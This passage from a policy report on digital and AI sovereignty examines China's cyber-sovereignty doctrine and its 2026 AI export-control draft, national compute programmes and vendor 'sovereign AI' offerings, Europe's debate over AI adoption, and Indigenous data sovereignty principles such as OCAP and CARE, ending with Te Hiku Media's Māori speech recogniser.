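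The duty not to interfere expanded considerably between 2015 and 2023. In Wuzhen, Xi was talking about surveillance, cyberattacks and political meddling. The Initiative, which appeared a year after the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, also opposes "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the AI supply chain. This addition is harder to defend as a matter of sovereignty, because a country that refuses to sell chips reduces China's capability without exercising authority over anyone in China.

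### How the right to regulate reaches AI

China has no general AI law. The National People's Congress put one in its legislative plans for 2025 and 2026, but no official draft is public, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*. Regulators have instead written rules for one kind of system at a time. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) identified three sets of rules as the most concrete: those on recommendation algorithms (2021), synthetically generated content (2022) and generative AI (2023, then in draft). Controlling information was a central goal of all three.

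China's generative AI rules took effect in August 2023. They require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit output that incites people to subvert state power. The rules are territorial in that they apply according to where the audience is. They cover services offered to the public in mainland China, including services from abroad, but exempt a Chinese company that develops a model without offering it to the public there. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, can call for technical measures against a foreign service that breaks the rules.

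China's regulation of AI goes beyond political censorship. In July 2026 it introduced measures on AI ethics, on agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) and on AI that imitates a person. In *China's new AI rules*, the lawyer Sarah Zhao finds that the measures share a principle many European regulators would accept, that AI should assist people and not deceive or exploit them. Later that month the Cyberspace Administration published a draft law against cyberbullying that, according to Conventus Law, would also make network companies monitor AI content. A rule with a popular purpose can therefore also extend the state's control over content.

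China also controls what data may leave the country. The Data Security Law of 2021 distinguishes "core data", which bears on national security and the lifelines of the economy, from "important data", which companies may send abroad only after a government security assessment. Exporting an AI model could bypass these controls, because its parameters retain some information from the data it was trained on. The export controls that the government proposed in October 2026 would close this gap by banning the export of models trained on core data and requiring a licence for those trained on important data.

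### Self-reliance

A country may have the right to regulate a foreign service but lack the means to replace it. In April 2016 Xi told officials that dependence on others for core technology was China's greatest hidden danger. In April 2025 he told the Communist Party's leadership to concentrate on advanced chips and basic software, so that China would control the whole system on which its AI runs. This focus on capability brings cyber sovereignty closer to Europe's concern about foreign suppliers. Xi's remedy is more ambitious than Europe's, though, because he wants domestic technology in the layers where a foreign government could cut China off.

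American chip controls have so far helped Anthropic and OpenAI stay ahead, although Chinese companies are finding workarounds, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Chinese analysts in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) say China once relied on imported technology and now both imports and exports it.

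The October proposal supports both descriptions. It covers methods for designing AI chips and connecting large numbers of them at high speed, so the government believes China has chip technology worth protecting. But it would give quick approval to Chinese companies that send chip designs abroad for manufacture. Quick approval would have little purpose if Chinese factories could already make everything Chinese designers need.

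### The October 2026 draft export controls

On 16 October 2026, two ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to China's catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. Of these, 23 are in AI, covering large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing, according to the Ministry of Commerce's *Announcement No. 48* (2026). The others are in biomedicine and solar power. The state news agency Xinhua reported that 14 of the 40 would be banned from export and 26 would require a licence. The consultation closed on 15 November. Until the final catalogue takes effect, companies must register before they transfer a listed technology abroad, license it for use there or give a foreigner control of its owner.

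The proposed bans include AI that writes and mutates malicious software, and agents built for defence, core government work or critical infrastructure. In *What Is the “Chinese AI Ban” About?*, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, gives some of the draft's numerical thresholds: more than 10²⁶ calculations, more than 2 trillion parameters, or abilities among the world's top ten. It presents these as objective standards that spare companies from guessing. The first two are objective, but a place in the top ten depends on the choice of tests and on competitors' latest releases.

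For models in the licensed category, the treatment depends on how they reach foreign users.

| How a Chinese company supplies a restricted model | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Through a website, an app or a programming interface (API) | No export licence |
| As a light version that runs on the user's own device | No export licence |
| On the company's own cloud abroad | Licence, which may be automatic |
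| On other servers abroad | Licence |
| As a new open-source release | Automatic licence |

Technology already in the public domain is exempt, so the many foreign developers who use existing Chinese open-weight models can keep using them. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax, two leading Chinese developers, have registered and gone ahead with open releases and foreign licensing.

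An Indonesian ministry that uses a Chinese model through an API depends on the supplier every day, whereas with a copy on its own servers it could keep working after a dispute with Beijing. The draft requires no licence for API access but may require one for the copy. This is a sensible way to protect technology, but it leaves foreign users with the kind of dependence that European governments fear from American suppliers. The easy terms for open-source releases reduce the problem considerably, as long as officials keep granting them. AsiaOne cites a July Reuters report that Chinese authorities had discussed restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models.

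Controlling what leaves the country is consistent with cyber sovereignty, but it fits less easily with the 2023 Initiative, in which China opposed barriers in the AI supply chain. The Commerce Ministry's spokesperson defended the draft by saying that it follows international practice, that all major economies control such exports and that it targets no country. But if such controls are normal practice, China can't object to American chip controls merely because they restrict exports, only to specifics such as their breadth or aim.

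Yuyuan Tantian objects that the United States sorts buyers by country and political camp, while China regulates the act of exporting. The objection has some merit, because the Chinese thresholds describe technologies. But the ministry also promises easier terms for technology sharing among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China launched, and favouring members is a way of sorting by country.

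### The argument from sovereign equality

Xi's argument in Wuzhen has roughly the following form, with one premise that he leaves unstated.

1. Under the UN Charter, all states are sovereign equals.
2. Sovereign equality covers every part of the relations between states, including cyberspace.
3. A sovereign state may decide how to govern at home, and its equals may not interfere in that decision. (This is the unstated premise.)
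4. Therefore each state may choose its own internet rules, others must not interfere, and all states should take part equally in making international rules.

The Charter directly supports the first premise. Mueller would reject the second because he regards cyberspace as a global commons, but governments have largely accepted that premise. In 2013, a UN group of experts that included Americans and Chinese agreed that state sovereignty applies to digital infrastructure on a state's territory.

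The argument's unstated premise is doubtful because it has two readings. It could mean that no foreign government has the authority to overrule a state's choice, which is a fair summary of international law where a state has not agreed otherwise. It could also mean that nobody else has a legitimate interest in that choice, but this doesn't follow from equality, and the same Charter commits its members to promoting human rights. The conclusion about rule-making also has a gap, because equality between states means that none should have a bigger say than another but doesn't show that states should make the rules without the engineers, companies and users who also have a stake in them.

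### Does it shield censorship?

Rights groups said China was trying to justify its control of the internet, according to DW's *China defends national sovereignty in cyberspace* (2015). The conference arrangements supported their claim, since China exempted participants from its block on Facebook, Twitter and Google (Capital FM, 2015).

The Chinese government replies that citizens already have freedom of speech online "in accordance with the law", as it wrote in the white paper. It also says that its regulation is "consistent with international practices", a phrase highlighted in CECC's *Government White Paper on Internet Claims Free Speech Protected* (2010), from a US congressional commission on China. Xi argued in Wuzhen that "order is the guarantee for freedom".

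None of these replies answers the objection. A freedom that exists in accordance with the law extends only as far as the law allows, and the white paper's list of prohibited content includes "damaging state honor and interests" and spreading rumours. Every country prohibits some content, such as fraud, and few people would dispute Xi's point about order if he meant only that. A ban on damaging the state's honour is different because the state is both the injured party and the judge.

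A defender of cyber sovereignty could make a better reply by accepting the narrow reading of the premise, on which sovereignty determines who decides but not whether the decision is good. China would keep its authority over its own internet, and foreigners could condemn how it uses that authority without interfering. But defenders could then no longer invoke sovereignty to answer criticism, which is one of its main uses.

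### Chinese law beyond Chinese borders

The other serious objection is that China has started to do what it tells others not to do. In April 2026 the government issued Decree 835 against "unjustified" extraterritorial jurisdiction by foreign states. *Legislative Restraint and Administrative Buffering* (CTILS, 2026), written by two lawyers, explains that Article 4 of the decree also affirms, for the first time in such express terms, that China may regulate conduct abroad that has an "appropriate connection" with China.

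Under the decree, the government can declare a foreign measure unjustified, after which nobody may carry it out without permission. If a cloud company then obeys an American sanctions order and cuts off a customer in Shanghai, the customer can sue it in a Chinese court. Regulators can also order the company to stop complying. If it disobeys, it may be fined or lose government contracts or the right to transfer data across the border. Companies that would otherwise suffer badly can apply for permission to comply with the foreign measure, an exception that the lawyers regard as a sign of restraint.

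Chinese officials and scholars defend the combination in two ways. First, they distinguish proper jurisdiction from the improper kind, which, according to Xinhua's *China issues rules on countermeasures against foreign states' unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2026), violates international law and harms China's interests. Where China and another state both have a claim to regulate the same conduct, the decree provides for treaties or consultation. The second defense is more practical. The legal scholar Liao Shiping argues in the Chinese journal *Global Law Review* that victims of American extraterritorial law get little help from American courts, which are slow and expensive, or from international law, which has gaps. Liao concludes that in the long run a state needs its own extraterritorial laws as a counterweight.

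Liao's argument is the more persuasive of the two, but it is an argument for deterrence. If every state follows it, there will be more extraterritorial law and less non-interference. The distinction between proper and improper jurisdiction would be more useful if a neutral party applied it. In August 2026, according to a Shenzhen government bulletin, China's Justice Ministry ruled that the EU had exercised improper jurisdiction through its cross-border inquiries into Chinese entities, made during an investigation of subsidies to the Chinese retailer JD.com. The EU can answer that it was policing its own market, which cyber sovereignty entitles a state to do. When one investigation touches two territories, both sides can appeal to sovereignty, and the principle provides no way to decide which should give way.

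### Who takes part in making the rules

Chinese texts combine the language of two approaches that critics often contrast. In the "multilateral" approach, which critics attribute to China, states make the rules, while in the "multistakeholder" approach, companies, engineers and civil society share in the decisions. Xi called for "a multilateral approach with multi-party participation", and the 2025 plan has a section on a "multi-stakeholder governance model". In that section, though, companies and researchers hold dialogues and exchange practices. For the international system as a whole, China uses the plan to call for multilateral governance that respects national sovereignty.

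The same arrangement exists inside China. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) found that mid-level officials, academics, journalists and policy researchers at technology companies all shaped the early AI rules. Lawyers who took part in discussions of the October draft told Yuyuan Tantian that the ministries had adjusted technical entries as the industry changed and adopted many of the companies' suggestions. These participants influence the rules, which are therefore not simply orders from a single office, but they have no share of the authority. An independent group campaigning against content controls has no comparable place in the process.

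### Comparison with the European meaning

| | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|
| Who is sovereign? | The Union, its members, and the people and companies in them | The state |
| Over what? | Mainly the clouds, data and technologies Europeans depend on | Online activity and public AI services in China, and increasingly the technology beneath them |
| Against whom? | Foreign governments and the suppliers they can command | Foreign governments, and anyone whose content the state considers harmful |
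| By what means? | Regulation, graded purchasing and support for alternatives | Content rules, blocking, data and export licences, and domestic technology |

The EU claims the same right to regulate within its own borders. Its AI Act covers foreign companies that put AI systems on the European market and, in some cases, those whose systems' output is used in Europe. The EU has also blocked foreign media, suspending the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik, including online, in March 2022. Both Chinese and EU law can forbid companies to comply with certain foreign measures. The EU has had such a law since 1996, while China's blocking rules date from 2021.

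Europe differs from China mainly in that people there can use the law against the authority that claims sovereignty. RT's French branch challenged the suspension in an EU court and lost, but the governments had to justify the measure as a limit on free expression. Chinese courts cannot strike down a law. In the Chinese texts, sovereignty belongs to the state, and individuals and businesses have only rights and duties under it. The Berlin Declaration's definition also does not include equal standing for all states in making international rules, which is central for China.

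The overlap on domestic regulation could give European regulators an argument against Chinese companies. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek how it handled Italians' personal data. The company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority then ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. Under China's Global AI Governance Initiative, a company that provides AI to Italians should strictly abide by Italian law.

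## National capacity: computing power on home soil

Few governments could afford self-reliance on the scale Xi wants, and many have started with a single layer of the AI stack, compute. In their view, a country is sovereign if it can train and run AI itself, on machines within its borders. This is one meaning of "sovereign AI", which is used more loosely for AI that a country can develop, run or govern on its own terms.

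Training an AI model takes far more computing power than running one. A tax office can run a finished model on a few servers, while training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips working together for months. A country with only enough compute to run models still has to get them from someone else.

The main argument for building computing capacity at home is that export controls and sanctions have shown that outsiders can restrict access to compute (*AI Infrastructure Sovereignty*, 2026). Existing capacity is also concentrated in rich countries, which had 97% of the capacity of the world's top 500 high-performance computing systems in June 2025, according to the World Bank.

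A country has less need to build its own data centres as long as somebody abroad is willing to rent it compute. Renting across borders is easy, and a researcher in Nairobi can hire chips in Ireland by the hour. Governments that build at home are paying for insurance against a refusal to rent, and how much protection they get depends on who might refuse.

### Location, operator and chips

*AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) separates three tests that politicians often merge. The location test measures how much AI compute is on a country's territory. The operator test identifies the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and the chip test identifies the nationality of the companies whose chips are inside.

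A data centre outside Lisbon that an American company runs on Nvidia chips would pass only the location test. Portuguese inspectors could enter it and the government could cut its power, but an American sanctions order could force the operator to drop a Portuguese customer within hours. If a Portuguese company took over the building, such an order would not reach the operator so easily, but the company, like Sferical AI in Sweden, would still depend on an American supplier for its chips. American export controls on Nvidia chips have already badly delayed Kazakhstan's first supercomputer, as Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026) report in *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*.

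Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu applied their tests to nine public cloud providers that together held about 70% of the world market, three each from the United States, China and Europe. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, the nine companies had 225 cloud regions, which are clusters of large, connected data centres. AI chips were available in 132 of these regions, across 33 countries. The United States had 26 of the 132, China 22 and the European Union 27. Only 24 of the 33 countries had hardware for training. Brazil was the only country in South America to pass the location test, and South Africa the only one in Africa.

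Only the United States, China and a handful of European countries had AI regions run by a company of their own. The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded*, which counts 32 countries instead of 33, reports that American companies run 87 of the AI regions. Since only 26 regions are in the United States, at least 61 of those 87 must be abroad.

Nvidia supplied most of the chips, so most countries fail the chip test too. The United States passes because the test depends on the seller's nationality. But factories in Taiwan make the vast majority of these chips, so even the United States would struggle to pass a stricter test based on where they are made.

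The census counts each region once, however many chips it has, and leaves out government supercomputers and small local providers, which many national programmes pay for.

In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) searched 193 countries, excluding the United States, and found 775 existing or planned data centre projects, worth $360 billion, up to the third quarter of 2024. American companies operated 18% of the projects but 48% of the total by value. Among projects with a reported AI use, the American share by value was 56%. Domestic operators had 11% of the total value and Chinese operators 5%, though Chinese projects are probably undercounted.

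The true American share may well be higher than 48%, because more than a third of the value belonged to projects with no identified operator. American companies had about three quarters of the value whose operator is known. International law lets a state claim jurisdiction over its own companies abroad as well as over its territory, so the United States could make a legal claim over each project these companies operate. Richardson and colleagues note that whether a claim would lead to control depends on enforcement and on how far the company cooperates.

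### Four national programmes

Canada launched a Sovereign AI Compute Strategy in December 2024, with C$2 billion to spend over five years. Up to C$1 billion is for public supercomputers, up to C$700 million for commercial data centres, and up to C$300 million for helping smaller companies pay for computing. The first award, of up to C$240 million, went to the Toronto AI developer Cohere, which would use it to buy capacity in a new Canadian data centre run by CoreWeave, an American cloud company. That purchase passed the location test but failed the other two. The public supercomputers should do better on the operator test.

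India's government approved its IndiaAI Mission in March 2024, with about ₹10,372 crore (roughly $1.25 billion) over five years, not all of it for compute. The mission subsidises the rent that researchers and start-ups pay for chips in private data centres. Syed, Silaghi and colleagues (2026), in *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty*, count 34,381 chips at 14 cloud providers. Most of the providers are Indian, which is a better result than Canada's first award, and no single provider could shut the programme down. The drawback is that the providers average fewer than 2,500 chips each, which suits many small users much better than anyone training a frontier model.

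The United Arab Emirates has a much larger project, Stargate UAE, a planned 1-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi. The first 200 megawatts are due in 2026, and the campus may grow to 5 gigawatts. The Emirati company G42 is building the cluster, OpenAI and the American cloud company Oracle are to operate it, and Nvidia supplies the chips. The partners did not announce a budget, but Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors in August 2025 that a gigawatt of AI data centre costs $50–60 billion. At that price, Stargate UAE would cost about twenty times as much as the Canadian and Indian programmes together.

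The European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for AI gigafactories in February 2025. Groups of companies and public bodies would build them, with around 100,000 advanced chips planned for each. Whether the gigafactories pass the operator test depends on which groups win. They will almost certainly fail the chip test, because no European company sells a substitute for Nvidia's chips at that scale.

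| Programme | Location | Operator | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's compute strategy | Canada | Public bodies and private companies, some of them American | Mainly American |
| IndiaAI Mission | India | Mostly Indian companies | Mainly American |
| Stargate UAE | Abu Dhabi | OpenAI and Oracle | Nvidia |
| EU gigafactories | EU | Public-private groups | Foreign, most likely American |

All four programmes pass the location test and fail the chip test. They differ only on the operator test, on which the richest programme does worst.

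### National budgets and company budgets

Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* reported in October 2026 that Amazon planned to spend about $220 billion on capital projects that year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. Together that is up to $740 billion, or about $2 billion a day. The table converts the public budgets to dollars at rough exchange rates and divides them by that daily figure.

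| Public budget | In US dollars | Time the four companies take to spend as much |
|---|---|---|
| Canada, five years | $1.4 billion | 17 hours |
| India, five years | $1.25 billion | 15 hours |
| EU gigafactory fund | $23 billion | 11 days |

The comparison is somewhat unfair because Amazon's total includes warehouses, all four companies build for customers around the world, and governments hope their money will attract private investment. But even if only half of the companies' spending went to AI, they would spend as much on it in a little over three weeks as the entire EU fund. At Huang's price, the fund alone would buy less than half a gigawatt.

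These budgets are therefore too small to compete at the frontier of AI, but they can pay for much else, including university research, hospital systems that keep patient records in the country, and running open-weight models trained by others. A government could keep a promise to voters to provide those things, but not a promise of independence in AI.

### Electricity and water

Domestic computing capacity also needs domestic electricity and, often, water. Syed and colleagues modelled the same cluster of 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips in four countries. Eight such chips draw up to 10.2 kilowatts, so the cluster draws up to 1.31 megawatts, or about 11.4 million kilowatt-hours a year. Evaporative cooling in a desert climate uses up to 3 litres of water per kilowatt-hour, which comes to as much as 34.3 million litres a year in the UAE. Cooling and other overheads can add 80% to the electricity use,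 and the emissions depend on how each country generates its power.

| Country | Water per year, evaporative cooling | CO₂ per year |
|---|---|---|
| UAE | 34.3 million litres | 9,624 tonnes |
| Bangladesh | 32.0 million litres | 14,330 tonnes |
| India | 22.9 million litres | 13,795 tonnes |
| Kenya | 13.7 million litres | 1,964 tonnes |

The UAE cluster would need only about as much water as 190 residents, who each use over 500 litres a day. But a full gigawatt of computing capacity with the same cooling would use some 26 billion litres a year, as much as 144,000 residents. The country gets 42% of its drinking water from desalination, which takes a lot of energy. Immersing the chips in liquid would cut the cluster's water use by 98%.

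Carbon emissions are harder to reduce through engineering because they depend on the national grid. In Sweden the same cluster would emit only 412 tonnes of CO₂ a year. A Bangladeshi government that insisted on the location test instead of renting in Sweden would add nearly 14,000 tonnes a year. It would also have to find a site in a country where more than a fifth of the land floods in an average year, a problem that Bangladesh's AI policy documents do not address.

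Syed and colleagues conclude that no country can maximise AI sovereignty while minimising environmental damage and keeping water and power affordable for its citizens. They modelled only four cases, which is too few to support a claim about every country, and Sweden looks like a possible exception. But the conflict is real for countries with dirty grids and scarce water, and their national AI strategies mostly ignore it. Syed and colleagues recommend that these countries use small language models and not train frontier models, which would reduce environmental damage and pressure on water and power but also mean scaling back their AI ambitions.

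### Sovereignty as a product

Companies that sell computing hardware generate much of the demand for national compute. In November 2023, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a conference in Paris that every country needed to build its own sovereign AI. Nvidia defines this as a nation's ability to produce AI with its "own infrastructure, data, workforce, and business networks", which leaves out who makes the chips. According to Meinhardt and colleagues, sovereign AI reportedly brings Nvidia about $30 billion, or 14% of its revenue.

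American companies sell three rather different things under this name.

Nvidia sells "AI factories", complete data centres that a country can sometimes have running within 90 days. Meinhardt and colleagues found them in 25 countries by June 2026. The operator is often a national telecom company, such as Telconet in Ecuador, so an AI factory can pass both the location test and the operator test.

Microsoft, Google and Amazon sell sovereign clouds. In the lightest version, the American company runs everything, but the data stays in the country and customers can hold their own encryption keys. In another, a local partner runs the service on American technology, as S3NS does in France. Defence ministries and intelligence agencies can buy systems that are cut off from the company's global network. Microsoft and Amazon have also promised to go to court to fight any order to suspend their European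 services. Meinhardt and colleagues convincingly interpret this as an admission that the companies could receive such an order.

OpenAI sells countries access to its models through its OpenAI for Countries programme, which had 18 national initiatives under way in June 2026. About half of them involved Stargate data centres, and six concerned only education. A partner country can have ChatGPT adapted to its language and hosted on its soil, but it cannot inspect or modify the underlying model. OpenAI is open about this, arguing that owning a model is not feasible for most countries. Partners also depend on OpenAI's plans. For example, the company has shelved Stargate UK, which the British government had been counting on.

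Meinhardt and colleagues find it paradoxical that products sold as a way to gain independence tie their buyers more closely to American companies. Programmers who have written for Nvidia's chips, for example, would have to rewrite much of their code to switch to a rival's.

Whether the buyer ends up more dependent depends on what it would have done otherwise. If Ecuador had no AI compute before, it has a new dependence on Nvidia. If it would otherwise have rented from an American cloud provider, an AI factory run by Telconet is a step towards independence, because no such provider can quickly switch it off. The objection is strongest against OpenAI's offer, because the buyer could keep little besides the local building if the two sides fell out.

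Brookings (2026) recommends "managed interdependence", in which a government maps its dependencies layer by layer and spreads them over several suppliers. This is a sensible way to guard against a supplier that raises its prices or cancels a project. It helps less against the American government, because the most viable rivals to these American companies are also American.

### The comparison with oil

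Yew and colleagues compare today's vendors to the foreign oil companies that worked in the Middle East before governments there nationalised the industry. Aramco, now Saudi Arabia's state oil company, was then American. It described its business as a partnership and as help in building a modern nation. The Saudi monarchy encouraged this description because it also supported the king's authority. Yew and colleagues find the same vocabulary, including the word "partnership", in Nvidia's announcements.

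The comparison with oil is more useful when applied to technical knowledge. In Iran, the Anglo-Persian Oil Company calculated the government's royalties with formulas so technical that they kept larger questions about who controlled the oil from being discussed. From the 1970s, new kinds of contract gave producing countries more formal ownership, but a government that could not examine a company's operations might still have only "token authority" over it. A ministry that owns its AI factory but relies on Nvidia's engineers to run it would be in a similar position. Yew and colleagues therefore want governments to measure how much technical skill a vendor passes on.

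They also admit that the analogy is imperfect. Oil companies paid for access to something the host country had, whereas AI companies are selling something it lacks, which considerably weakens the host's bargaining position. When Saudi Arabia took over Aramco, the oil was still in Saudi Arabia. A government that seized an AI factory would get chips that lose value every year and would have no claim on the next generation. The host does control land, water and electricity, which are useful in bargaining while vendors are short of them.

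Lehdonvirta told the New York Times that countries that produce compute could gain the kind of influence oil producers have had, because they control access to a critical resource. By this comparison, the United States is a major producer, like Saudi Arabia, and the countries buying AI factories are still importers.

### Europe's turn towards industrial use

Some European leaders now doubt that this is the layer to compete over. In 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, called European AI essential to Europe's future independence. On 16 September 2026 she told the European Parliament that Europeans "do not need to be the ones who develop the frontier technology" to get the most value from it. Soares and Jahangir call this a major shift in *What Von der Leyen’s State of the Union Means* (2026).

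Jim Hagemann Snabe, the EU's special envoy for industrial AI, had made the same case to the 27 commissioners at a private seminar on 4 September. He told them that using AI to raise Europe's slow productivity mattered more than racing to build the best models, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU’s AI envoy tells commissioners to focus on using AI*. The European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026) lists health, transport, farming and advanced manufacturing among its target sectors and says that Europe has the data for them. Snabe also chairs the supervisory board of Siemens, which makes industrial equipment and software, and his appointment drew complaints about a conflict of interest.

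The case for the turn rests on the claim that most of the value in the AI stack is in the applications at the top and that Europe can buy the layers beneath. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, likewise finds that for countries behind the frontier, adopting AI quickly can matter more than pursuing sovereignty. The spending figures support this view. If Europe cannot match the American companies' budgets, money spent on getting hospitals to use AI may well do more good than money spent on a losing attempt to compete with those companies.

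Opponents doubt that Europe can safely keep buying from abroad. Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, warned in August that Europe risked becoming a spectator that sends its skilled workers abroad and pays a high price for American or Chinese AI, according to The National (2026). In September the former commissioner Margrethe Vestager and the economist Philippe Aghion called for Europe to hold 15% of the world's compute by 2030. The German MEP Axel Voss instead criticised the Commission for being too slow to enforce its AI law.

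By the end of November, Snabe's views had moved somewhat closer to those of Vestager and Aghion. In the blueprint he gave von der Leyen on 30 November, he still said that Europe was far behind in developing AI and that its best chance was in applying it. But he also recommended raising Europe's share of world compute from under 5% to 15% by 2030, setting up a European chip design house, and developing European models for research and cybersecurity, as B.T.'s *Europa har 12 til 18 måneder til at komme med i AI-kapløbet* (2026) reports. He gave Europe 12 to 18 months to act.

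The 15% target is harder to meet than it sounds because it is a share of a growing total. Europe would need at least six times its current compute if the world's total doubled by 2030, and thirty times if it grew tenfold. The gigafactory fund is far too small for that.

Still, a government can consistently want the compute without the frontier model. A European hospital group could run an open-weight model, or one licensed from abroad, on machines that no foreign government can switch off. Its model would be older or weaker than the best available, but that may not matter much for reading X-rays or scheduling operations. The adoption strategy makes such a reserve more valuable, because the more European hospitals and railways rely on AI, the more damage a foreign supplier could do by withdrawing it.

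## Indigenous peoples: collective authority over data, language and knowledge

A data centre that gives a government more control over AI can leave an Indigenous people with less control over its land. A state and an Indigenous people within its borders can therefore both claim digital sovereignty but disagree about whether the data centre should be built. In July 2026 Maren Storslett, from the executive council of the Sámi Parliament in Norway, told a United Nations panel that large data centres and related mining were already putting heavy pressure on Sámi territory. Mongabay's *AI is a double-edged sword for Indigenous stewardship, say U.N. experts* (2026) reports that experts at another UN forum that year asked governments to prevent land-grabbing and water exploitation for data centres.

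Indigenous data sovereignty is the right of Indigenous peoples to govern data about their people, lands, languages and knowledge, whoever holds the data. In cloud computing, "data sovereignty" usually means that data falls under the law of the country where the servers are. Sapignoli and Hudson (2026) explain in *Indigenous-led futures in Artificial Intelligence* that the Indigenous movement instead wants data to fall under the law of the nation it comes from. On this view, a recording of a Māori elder stored on a server in Virginia is still subject to Māori rules about who may use it.

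Indigenous peoples often make this claim against the state. In India, a government programme to digitise land records dispossessed Adivasi communities because it failed to account for collective ownership, according to the UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples' *Right of Indigenous Peoples to data* (2025). Norway, by contrast, publishes no statistics by ethnicity, partly because of past misuse, which leaves the Sámi without figures on their own health or housing. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance, a network founded in 2019, therefore campaigns both for Indigenous control of data and for Indigenous governments to get the data they need.

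### The UN Declaration

The main legal source for this authority is the Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the United Nations General Assembly adopted in September 2007. None of its 46 articles mentions data, so advocates derive a right to authority over data from more general articles. Articles 3 and 4 recognize Indigenous peoples' right to self-determination and to govern their internal affairs. Article 31 adds a right to "maintain, control, protect and develop" their cultural heritage and traditional knowledge, including oral traditions. Article 19 requires states to consult a people's own representatives to obtain its free, prior and informed consent before adopting measures that may affect it. Consent must be given without pressure, before the decision is made, and with knowledge of what the decision involves.

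Article 46 rules out any reading that would break up an existing state, so the Declaration supports authority within states, which falls short of the supreme authority in the Stanford definition. Advocates reply that states did not create this authority. Albert Barume, the UN special rapporteur on the rights of Indigenous peoples, wrote that Indigenous land rights "do not originate from state authority or recognition", as ICT's *Indigenous land defenders are being killed and AI is scraping their knowledge* reports. Kukutai and Taylor's *Indigenous Data Sovereignty* (2016), the first book on the subject, similarly calls the rights over data "inherent and inalienable". That may be true, but a people whose recordings are stored on a foreign server still needs a court to enforce those rights.

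### OCAP

The First Nations, the largest group of Indigenous peoples in Canada, had rules for data well before the Declaration. According to the First Nations Information Governance Centre (2022), they developed the OCAP principles (ownership, control, access and possession) in 1998 in response to research that had ignored their interests. The last column of the table applies these principles to an invented case in which a university surveys diabetes in a First Nation of 2,000 people.

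| Principle | What it means | In the diabetes survey |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | The community owns its information collectively | The answers belong to the community as well as to the people who gave them |
| Control | The community decides who uses the data, how, and on what conditions | It must approve any later study of the same answers |
| Access | The community can get its data wherever it is | The university must let it see the results |
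| Possession | The community has physical control of the data | The community, or a body it trusts, keeps the files |

The first version was OCA (ownership, control and access), and the steering committee soon added possession. The first three principles give a community authority over its data, which a university can ignore. Possession was a wise addition because a community that keeps the only copy can refuse to share it.

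The best argument for giving a group authority over data is that individual privacy is not enough. If the university deletes the names from the survey, most privacy laws no longer apply, but a newspaper story about the community's diabetes rate could still affect every member, including those who never took part.

### CARE and FAIR

In November 2018 an international workshop in Gaborone, Botswana, drafted the CARE principles, which any Indigenous people could use. The University of Cambridge's *CARE principles* explains what the four letters stand for.

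| CARE principle | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Collective benefit | Data systems must work in ways that let Indigenous peoples benefit from the data |
| Authority to control | Others must recognise Indigenous peoples' rights in the data and respect their authority over it |
| Responsibility | Those who work with the data must share how they use it to support self-determination and collective benefit |
| Ethics | Indigenous peoples' rights and wellbeing should be the main concern at every stage |

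The name CARE is a reply to FAIR, an earlier set of principles for making scientific data findable, accessible, interoperable (able to work with other data and software) and reusable. LINCS's *CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* argues that such principles ignore differences in power and the history behind the data. Cambridge describes CARE as a complement to FAIR, and the two are compatible up to a point. FAIR does not require data to be open to everyone, so an archive can list a recording publicly and give access only to people who apply.

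FAIR and CARE conflict over how data is reused. Suppose a people has a database of its medicinal plants. Under FAIR, outsiders should be able to find it, combine it with other data and reuse it for purposes its makers did not foresee. Under CARE, someone with authority must judge whether each purpose benefits the people, and may decide that even the catalogue entry reveals too much. Once a drug company has merged the records with many others, the original conditions are easily lost. *The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* (2020) describes a tension between protecting Indigenous rights and supporting open data and machine learning. AI training makes the conflict worse because programs can collect audio from millions of web pages without anyone asking permission.

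### Te Hiku Media's speech recogniser

Te Hiku Media is a charitable broadcaster that belongs to five iwi (tribes) in the far north of New Zealand. Over more than 30 years it has built an archive of about 1,000 hours of recordings of native speakers of te reo Māori, the Māori language. Transcribing them by hand would have taken years, and existing speech recognition software did not work for te reo Māori, so Te Hiku decided to make its own.

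A speech recogniser learns from recordings paired with the correct text. Te Hiku first explained the project to elders and asked them to come to the station and read phrases aloud. It needed far more speech than the elders could provide, including speech from children and second-language learners, so it ran a public campaign. In ten days, more than 2,500 people signed up and read over 200,000 phrases, according to NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*. The campaign produced about 300 hours of labelled speech. Mahelona and Jones, both of Te Hiku, report in *Indigenous ASR* (2020) that they used this speech to train the first automatic speech recogniser for Māori.

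*Māori Text-to-Speech Model Spurns Big Tech's Values* (2026) reports that the system now reaches 92% accuracy on Māori and 82% on speech that mixes Māori and English. If accuracy is measured by word, about one Māori word in twelve is wrong. An archivist would still have to correct the transcripts, but correcting them is much faster than typing them from scratch.

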